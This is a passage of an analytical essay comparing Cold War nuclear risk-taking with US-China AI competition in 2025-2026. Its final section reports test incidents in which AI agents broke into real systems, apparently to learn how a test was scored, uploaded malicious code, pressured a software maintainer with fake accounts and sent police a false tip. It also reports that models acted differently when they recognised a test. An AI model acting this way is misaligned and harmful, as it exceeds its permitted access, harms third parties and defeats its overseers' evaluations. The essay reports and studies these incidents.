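Eisenhower knew the danger of authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *Safety Not Guaranteed* quotes his worry about "something foolish down the chain of command". Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows him repeatedly tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident. In 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted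 that speed might require more delegation. But the final text did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so if Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany, the American commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

A 1964 summary for President Lyndon Johnson, which the National Security Archive later obtained, describes limits on commanders' authority to fire. They had to make every effort to reach the president first, except when firing at targets such as incoming bombers or submarines about to launch. If the Soviets attacked only American forces overseas, commanders could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory.

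Eisenhower adopted the policy in anticipation of a Soviet attack. His guidelines of May 1957 came three months before the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union could hardly respond to permissions that only a handful of Americans had read, unless its spies found out about them, so this case shows at most one state taking on risk in response to the other. The secrecy also rules out brinkmanship, which requires a danger that the rival can see.

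His successors kept the policy despite warnings against it. In January 1961 John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that advance permission was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, and Johnson did.

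Johnson partly reversed the policy four years later. Until October 1968, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for a conventional response to a conventional attack. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow said of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* records senior officers agreeing one after another.

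The United States made the change without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Burr links it to the recognition that neither side could win a nuclear war, which had made an automatic all-out attack both less useful and more dangerous. He does not know why the change took until 1968. Delegation in some form continued at least into the late 1980s, and in 1998 the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that elements of it still existed.

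### High alert and false alarms

A missile can fly between the United States and Russia in about half an hour. From the late 1950s the United States kept part of its nuclear force ready to leave within minutes, so that a surprise attack could not destroy it on the ground, and the Soviet Union later did the same with many of its missiles. In this case the two states were responding to each other, because each side's fast missiles gave the other a reason to be able to launch quickly.

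High alert leaves little time to find out whether a warning is real. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found that the warning was false. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm although he wasn't certain.

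Both governments knew of such failures. The Americans repaired the faults and built a separate centre for testing warning software, but neither side gave up high alert. The incidents probably show both that the checks worked and that the two countries were lucky in who was on duty. Several independent sensors exposed the 1979 error quickly, while in 1983 much depended on one man's judgement.

Delegation, alert and false alarms are more dangerous together than apart. The yearly chance of a war by mistake is roughly

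$$f \times d \times s$$

where f is the number of serious false alarms a year, d is the chance that someone must decide before the alarm is cleared up, and s is the chance that this person then fires. More sensitive warning systems raise f, high alert raises d, and giving more people authority may raise s. If three separate decisions each double one of these numbers, the danger becomes eight times as great, though the officials behind each decision may think they have only doubled it.

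The same arithmetic makes it easier to reduce the risk. Halving any one of the numbers halves the total, so a government can offset an earlier step without reversing it.

### How states climbed back

Some of the most important safety measures of the Cold War reduced a danger without removing it, though other measures removed one entirely. Permissive action links are locks that keep a warhead from working until someone enters a code, which makes an unauthorised launch less likely even if the weapon stays on alert. The hotline gave leaders in Washington and Moscow a direct way to ask each other about a suspicious event.

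| Measure | What came before it | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Locks on American weapons in Europe, from 1962 | Members of Congress found bombs on allied bases poorly guarded | Advance permission for commanders |
| Hotline, June 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, when messages took hours | All weapons and alert levels |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Fallout, and the Cuban crisis | Underground tests |
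| End of flights with nuclear bombs on airborne alert, 1968 | Crashes in Spain and Greenland | Bombers on runways and missiles on alert |
| Narrower instructions to commanders, 1968 | No known accident | Delegation itself |
| American bombers off alert, 1991 | The end of the Cold War | Missiles on alert |

Most of these followed a scare, sometimes after a long delay. Nine years passed between Bravo and the test ban, and in that time the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. Ploughshares' *Sixty Years Under the Shadow of Castle Bravo* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms-control official, who recalled the Cuban crisis and the mothers who had found radioactive material in their children's milk.

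States were most willing to give up what they did not need. The test ban ended the fallout that had angered the public, but it let both sides keep improving their weapons through underground tests. It also covered the tests that were easiest to detect from abroad, while the two governments could not agree on inspections to enforce a ban on underground ones. This fits the models in which a state's restraint depends on whether it can see what its rival is doing.

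Later agreements went further. Treaties in 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and a 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Such large reductions by rivals who deeply distrusted each other are strong evidence against the idea that a race can only get worse. The agreements were not permanent, though. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations in the second case.

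### Getting used to danger

Some of the nuclear record may have little to do with rivalry between states. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the shuttle disaster "normalization of deviance", because each safe flight made a known fault seem more acceptable. She found that people at NASA had mostly followed the rules but had gradually changed what counted as an acceptable risk. They were under pressure to keep to a schedule, but no rival was taking similar risks in response.

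Johnson's decision in 1964 looks a little like this. He approved the instructions to commanders on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as those Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. The policy had been in place under both presidents without disaster, and that precedent may have influenced Johnson more than McNamara's objection the year before.

Other decisions do not fit the pattern of states getting used to a risk because nothing has gone wrong. The scientists of 1945 had no earlier successes to reassure them. Eisenhower kept tightening his instructions instead of growing casual about them. Johnson's advisers called the policy dangerous in 1968, after nine quiet years that, under this pattern, would have led them to see it as normal.

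The end of the Cold War might have shown whether rivalry or habit kept missiles on high alert. If rivalry were the only cause, the missiles should have come off alert once it faded. They stayed on alert, which favours habit, but Russia also kept enough missiles to destroy the United States, so a planner could still cite the Russian threat as a reason for high alert. A rival's threat may start a dangerous practice that habit then keeps going, and in that case reassurance from the rival would not be enough to end it.

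### What the record cannot show

Historians can study the nuclear arms race only in worlds that survived it. Whether the race were to destroy 1 in every 100 worlds like this one or 60 in every 100, historians in the surviving worlds would find no final catastrophe in their past, so its absence doesn't show that the risk was low. False alarms and narrow escapes are more informative, because a more dangerous world should have more of them, but survivors still see only the ones that ended well.

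There are also few cases, and most of the detailed evidence is American. The instructions to commanders came out in parts in 1998, 2001 and 2012, and some passages are still secret. There is much less evidence of what Soviet leaders knew or how they reacted. American records can show that US officials feared a Soviet step, but they seldom show that the Soviet Union was responding to American steps.

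Finally, most nuclear danger comes from people deciding to use a weapon, even if a false alarm misleads them. A lock or a telephone line helps because the warhead does nothing while they hesitate, but an advanced AI that its makers could no longer control might keep acting while they decided what to do. The ignition question is closer to the AI case, since it was about whether a single test could destroy everyone without any hostile decision. But the physicists could write down the conditions for a runaway fire and later measure the number they had been missing, while nobody has such an equation for the loss of control over AI.

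## What the United States and China have done since 2025

The public record on AI competition consists mostly of orders, plans, rules and speeches, in which officials give the reasons they want people to hear. These sources can still show whether a government increased or reduced its demands on AI developers, whether it cited the other country as the reason, and whether the other country responded. Chip controls and military AI need separate treatment because a government can slow its rival or change its own weapons without changing its demands on developers.

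### American rules for AI developers

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. A few days later, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), he ordered officials to change policies that might hold back AI development.

On the day of the repeal, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Trump had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, so R1 can't have caused it. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The remark appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based largely on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh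 and three co-authors.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Officials proposed to cut red tape, discourage U.S. states from regulating AI and speed up military purchases. They also wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidelines. The plan did support research on how models work and government testing for national-security risks, but on balance it loosened safety measures and used the race to justify doing so.

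Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it describes the kind of effect that a gradual slide requires, in which one state's announcement weakens the case for caution in the other.

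By May 2026 the administration had drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily show the government their most powerful models before release. Trump postponed the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also cites people who said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend. Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) mentions that Trump was speaking at an event about loosening a rule on refrigerants. He was therefore also cutting regulation in a field where nobody was talking about a race with China.

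Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
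3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Every part of this is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR. An official later told CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

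In the order, the administration asked more of developers than it had before, and Cameron (2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. But the order's review period was up to two months shorter than the draft's. Concern about China and pressure from the industry both pushed toward a shorter period, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The order also covers only cyberattacks, so it would not catch a model that posed no hacking threat but was hard to control in other ways.

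In *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US issues new AI executive order"), published on a Chinese military news site, Wang (2026) describes the order as a compromise between innovation and security, but also as a step toward American AI hegemony and a new military-industrial complex. Wang suspects that the NSA's tests are meant to keep the use of the best models in government hands. Arbel and Tokson warn of this kind of misunderstanding, known as a security dilemma, in which one state takes a defensive measure and the other sees a threat. However, Wang is one commentator and does not speak for the Chinese government, and no Chinese rule is known to have changed in response.

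### China's plans and rules

American fears of an AI race go back to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's later plans are less dramatic. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry and public services, and according to Transformer it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests that it is aiming for wide adoption rather than trying to win a race.

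China requires more of its AI developers than the United States does, at least on paper. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and keep their chatbots' answers within political limits. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. The stated purposes of these rules are mainly domestic. The rules tighten the state's control over AI output, but a model that never produces criticism of the government could still be dangerous in other ways.

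Chinese companies have also released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Outsiders can look for faults in these models, but users can also remove the safeguards, and a developer that later discovers a danger cannot recall the copies. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) describes a mixed strategy of open weights where they help Chinese technology to spread and tight control in finance, transport and public services. The releases seem to be aimed at adoption, though they also put pressure on American companies that charge for access.

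### Chips

The most powerful AI models need very large numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States has used this to slow China, though not consistently:

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** In its last days, it issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covers some model weights.
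- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- **Summer 2025:** It lets Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China.
- **January 2026:** It stops refusing almost all licences for stronger chips such as Nvidia's H200 and starts reviewing applications case by case.
- **May 2026:** It reminds exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence even if they operate outside China.
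- **November 2026:** It restricts China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

The January 2026 rule required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the chips, that sales to China would not use up factory capacity needed for American customers, and that the buyer had adequate security (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. These conditions protect American supply and guard against misuse, but they do not require the buyer to develop AI safely.

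Loosening the controls had a competitive purpose too. According to Transformer, David Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. The Chinese government responded to the H20 sales by summoning Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in the chips, which Nvidia denied. UTS expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency.

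Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could rent them in other countries. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its rule of 19 November 2026 as a way to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, which is very few by the standards of the leading laboratories. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting up its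 chips.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the administration sees a high risk of smuggling. The same rule made chips harder for Chinese companies to get, but it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the special export category that controlled model weights.

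China protested on 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department announced the rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). There had been a similar exchange in October, when the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry replied that China gave equal weight to development and security (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). In these exchanges the two governments restricted trade or threatened to, and neither relaxed a safety rule in response.

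The controls could indirectly make AI development safer or more dangerous. If they widen the American lead, developers may feel able to take more care. But they might also make China more hostile and more willing to take risks, as the trailing state does in the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

### Military AI

The clearest statement that fear of a rival justifies more risk comes from the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Early in 2026 he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI in a range of systems. He called military AI a race in which speed wins, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Formal models of a race describe the same trade-off between speed and safety. It is less clear how far the armed forces have acted on Hegseth's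 view.

The Pentagon has also fought the American developer Anthropic over limits on the use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

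This dispute removed a supplier's pressure for restraint, but it is weaker evidence of a race than Hegseth's order is, because even a government with no rival might object to a company deciding how its army can use a product.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race is lowering the safety standard for military AI. Engineers usually set a risk threshold, above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He wanted technologists to estimate the risk and society to decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now do both, and use China to justify thresholds that no legislature has debated. They expect this to weaken the United States, because enemies can exploit unreliable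 systems.

Starr developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not have to erode safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably agree, since they want AI to meet the same standards. Their evidence for erosion is largely that companies have redefined words such as "safety" and "red-teaming", and it does not show that the military has approved systems it would once have rejected. Hegseth's order, which came later, is closer to what they feared. Hegseth weighed imperfect alignment against delay, but the quoted sentence does not specify how imperfect alignment would have to be to be too dangerous.

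In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement demanded little of either leader, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to verify compliance. It still allows AI in the warning systems and war plans that would inform the human's choice, where AI could cause false alarms or catch them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a counterattack if the leadership had been killed, and suggest that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

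### Is this a reciprocal slide?

If the two countries were on a reciprocal slide, one state's relaxation of safety should make the other more likely to relax its own.

| Step | Effect on safety rules | Rival named as a reason? | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US repeals safety reporting, January 2025 | Looser | Only afterwards | None |
| DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | None | No | US officials cite it against regulation |
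| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly looser | Yes | Harder to argue for guardrails in China, by one account |
| US resumes H20 sales, summer 2025 | None | Yes | China summons Nvidia |
| China requires AI labels, September 2025 | Tighter | No | None |
| Trump postpones the review order, May 2026 | Looser than planned | Yes | None |
| Trump signs a shorter version, June 2026 | Tighter than before | Only as unnamed "adversaries" | Criticism on a Chinese military site |
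| US restricts remote access to chips, November 2026 | None | Yes | China threatens countermeasures |

American officials twice cited competition as a reason to ask less of developers, in the Action Plan and when Trump postponed the review order. Nothing in the table shows Chinese officials relaxing a safety rule because of the United States, and the remark in Shanghai is the only sign of a link in that direction. China could still be taking more risk without outsiders knowing, since a laboratory that cuts short its testing has no reason to announce it.

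The June 2026 order also does not fit the slippery slope theory well, because the United States added a precaution without any concession from China. States on a slippery slope may still occasionally add a precaution, but the theory would be hard to test if every loosening counted as evidence for it and no tightening counted against it.

### A race that suits the companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors think that AI companies promoted the race because it helped them get contracts and avoid regulation. Transformer's examples go back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulating facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a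 website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

Samm Sacks described the tactic as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise calls the arms-race framing a vital asset for American AI firms.

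The best evidence for this view is that American officials have used the same race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI first. Trump's officials loosened some of those limits so that the world, including China, would depend on American technology. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia called them misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. If fear of China can support either policy, something else has to explain which one a government chooses, and one plausible explanation is the interests of the companies closest to it.

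Domestic politics also helps explain the timing of the remote-access rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Congress was pressing for tougher controls, and the treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the wish for good relations had delayed a competitive step.

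Officials may have had their own reasons despite the lobbying, and some of the people who warn about China clearly mean it. A false suspicion can start a slide into greater risk whether it comes from a spy or a lobbyist, so a self-serving story is no less likely to cause one. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same point when he calls the race a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

### Competition without a finish line

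Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race". The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon, but competition in AI has no comparable end, and knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress may help its rivals advance too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also train models on the output of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American companies learn from Chinese ones too, and Meta reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's techniques.

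Some technological leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson mention both, which depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, staff and products.

If they are right, a head start is worth less than governments believe. In the RAND example, accelerating was worthwhile if the expected loss from it was below 1.6. If copying raised the value of second place from 2 to 8, that limit would fall to 0.4, so a much smaller danger would make mutual restraint stable. This helps only if officials accept the argument, since they act on what they think a lead is worth.

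The biggest uncertainty is whether AI can improve itself. A country whose AI sped up its own development might gain a large lead before anyone could copy it. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, and think China may have the advantage in electricity. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously and think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of it.

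Rivals could gradually take on more risk even in a competition with no finish line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, firms compete for continuing profits rather than a final prize. Arbel and Tokson's argument weakens the case for expecting a final sprint more than the case for expecting a gradual increase in risk.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not visibly trying to reach superintelligence first, since they see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They say the United States has not been racing consistently either, because it keeps loosening its chip controls. According to Transformer, China's government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state programme would probably require. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested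 $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body to act in the world.

Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War*, a commentary piece in Modern Diplomacy, puts DeepSeek's V4 model three to six months behind its American equivalent in April 2026. The figure is rough and the source is weak, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have come that close without trying to catch up.

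China's modest spending also has more than one possible explanation. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. China may therefore be holding back because it cannot race, in which case more chips could change its behaviour. Or it may be holding back because it wants AI for economic growth. In that case, chip controls are restraining a competitor that was never pursuing superintelligence, and may give it a reason to do so.

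### Staying ahead as the safer course

Some people who accept that there is a race think the United States makes the world safer by winning it. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the country had a healthy lead when AI became dangerous, it could "cash in" part of that lead by spending the extra months on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that allied democracies advance quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that cooperate. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other country set the global standard.

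Formal models give this view some support. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that knows it is far enough ahead takes every precaution. The argument is strongest if the rival really would be more reckless, because a pause would then let the less careful side get the technology first.

Rendall and colleagues object that this course could provoke a Chinese attack or help a would-be dictator at home, and Katzke and Futerman warn of the same dangers. The leading country would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

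The review order was a small test of that willingness. If the American lead was three to six months, 90 days would have been half to all of it, and 30 days a sixth to a third. The actual delay would have been shorter, because developers can keep working while the government tests a finished model. Trump still objected, and gave the lead as his reason. A government that won't give up any of its lead gets no safety from having it. But Trump did sign the shorter version, so he was willing to give up some of the lead.

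### What the order of events cannot settle

The order of two steps does not show that the first caused the second. The repeal of Biden's order and the release of R1 happened on the same day, and neither was a response to the other. Two governments may also act at about the same time because both have seen the same breakthrough, as when o1 showed that reasoning models worked.

A state can also respond to a step that its rival has not yet taken, so American officials may have feared a Chinese move even if China had not moved first. Their stated reasons only partly show their motives. Trump may have postponed the order because of China, the companies, or his dislike of regulation, and he would have had reason to mention China in each case. Chinese officials may describe cautious plans in public while pursuing bolder ones in private.

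Comparing AI with other industries would show more about officials' motives than a longer list of dates would. If officials relaxed AI rules much more than rules in industries where China is no threat, that would suggest they were responding to competition with China, while equal relaxation everywhere would suggest a general dislike of regulation. Private records could also help, but they may stay secret for decades, as did the instructions that Eisenhower approved for his commanders in 1959, which became public almost forty years later.

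## Whether states stepped back after the warnings of 2026

On a slope, small accidents can warn two rivals of danger before a large one happens, whereas a cliff may give no warning. Several AI companies had such small accidents in 2026, so we can use that year to test whether warnings make states hold back.

An accident is much stronger evidence than a quiet step. In the earlier example, five quiet steps barely changed an official's mind. Now suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that companies can control their AI systems, and that a break-in is five times as likely if they cannot. After one break-in, the official should be about 83 percent sure that they cannot.

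A state can repair a fault or add a check and still race as hard as before, so the test for a gradual slide is whether the state gives up any speed or capability.

### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and in November California sued the company over it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

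Other developers disclosed similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered a real company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed the same of its Gemini model.

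The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found that no harm resulted. On 9 October Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip was marked as spam.

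The disclosed harm was small compared with the disasters in the race models, and some of the causes were easy to remove. For example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes another escape during a test less likely without slowing the development of new AI models.

Configuration errors do not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the British institute reports that when it replayed its scenario, the model attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test.

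### The staff letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The think tank IFP breaks their case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. None of these claims is about the break-ins, so the letter was not simply a reaction to them.

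IFP finds the first claim the best supported. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of their research by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR estimates that 99 percent of research tasks will be automated in 2032. It is less clear whether automation was already speeding up progress. As of August, the research group Epoch AI had seen no acceleration in its benchmarks. But in November METR calculated from OpenAI's records that errors in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

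The other two claims rest more on argument than on measurement. IFP also finds "pacing" too vague to guide policy and suggests a definition. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into putting existing AI to use.

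IFP's definition of pacing is looser than the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability grows no faster than safety. It would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. Governments may therefore accept it more readily, but it would prevent less of the danger if safety research could not keep up with the permitted speed.

### Calls from the companies, and the American reply

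In September some of the people building the most advanced models publicly called for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of racing.

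By then OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier-model development because of the Hugging Face break-in. This was one of the few responses in which anyone slowed down. But around the same time the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it said had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

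Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, but only as far as American companies could slow without losing their lead over China. Under this condition, they could slow less as China got closer, and not at all if it caught up, even if the technology had become more dangerous in the meantime.

Asked on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Trump rejected the idea. He said that the United States was "leading China in AI", that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins the race "wins". He favoured "guardrails" but called people who warned of AI's dangers "negative forces". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for these remarks. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, likewise wanted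 safety measures that would not erode the country's lead.

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the reasoning: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. His argument assumes that China won't pause, so it fits a distrustful player in a stag hunt better than one in a prisoner's dilemma. If he meant it literally, evidence that China would pause should change his mind. But his second remark implies that losing would be so bad that the evidence would have to be very good.

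### How China responded

China's foreign ministry reacted mainly to Amodei, who had proposed slowing down but had tied this to keeping China behind. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI. The ministry treated Amodei's proposal as hostile, so a call for restraint prompted by a warning had increased mistrust.

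Chinese experts in the same article criticised Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University, said that fear of rivals catching up was leading the United States to neglect safety. None of the experts proposed that China slow down, and the technology analyst Ma Jihua said that the United States would not constrain its progress. Because Global Times chose the experts, their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think in private.

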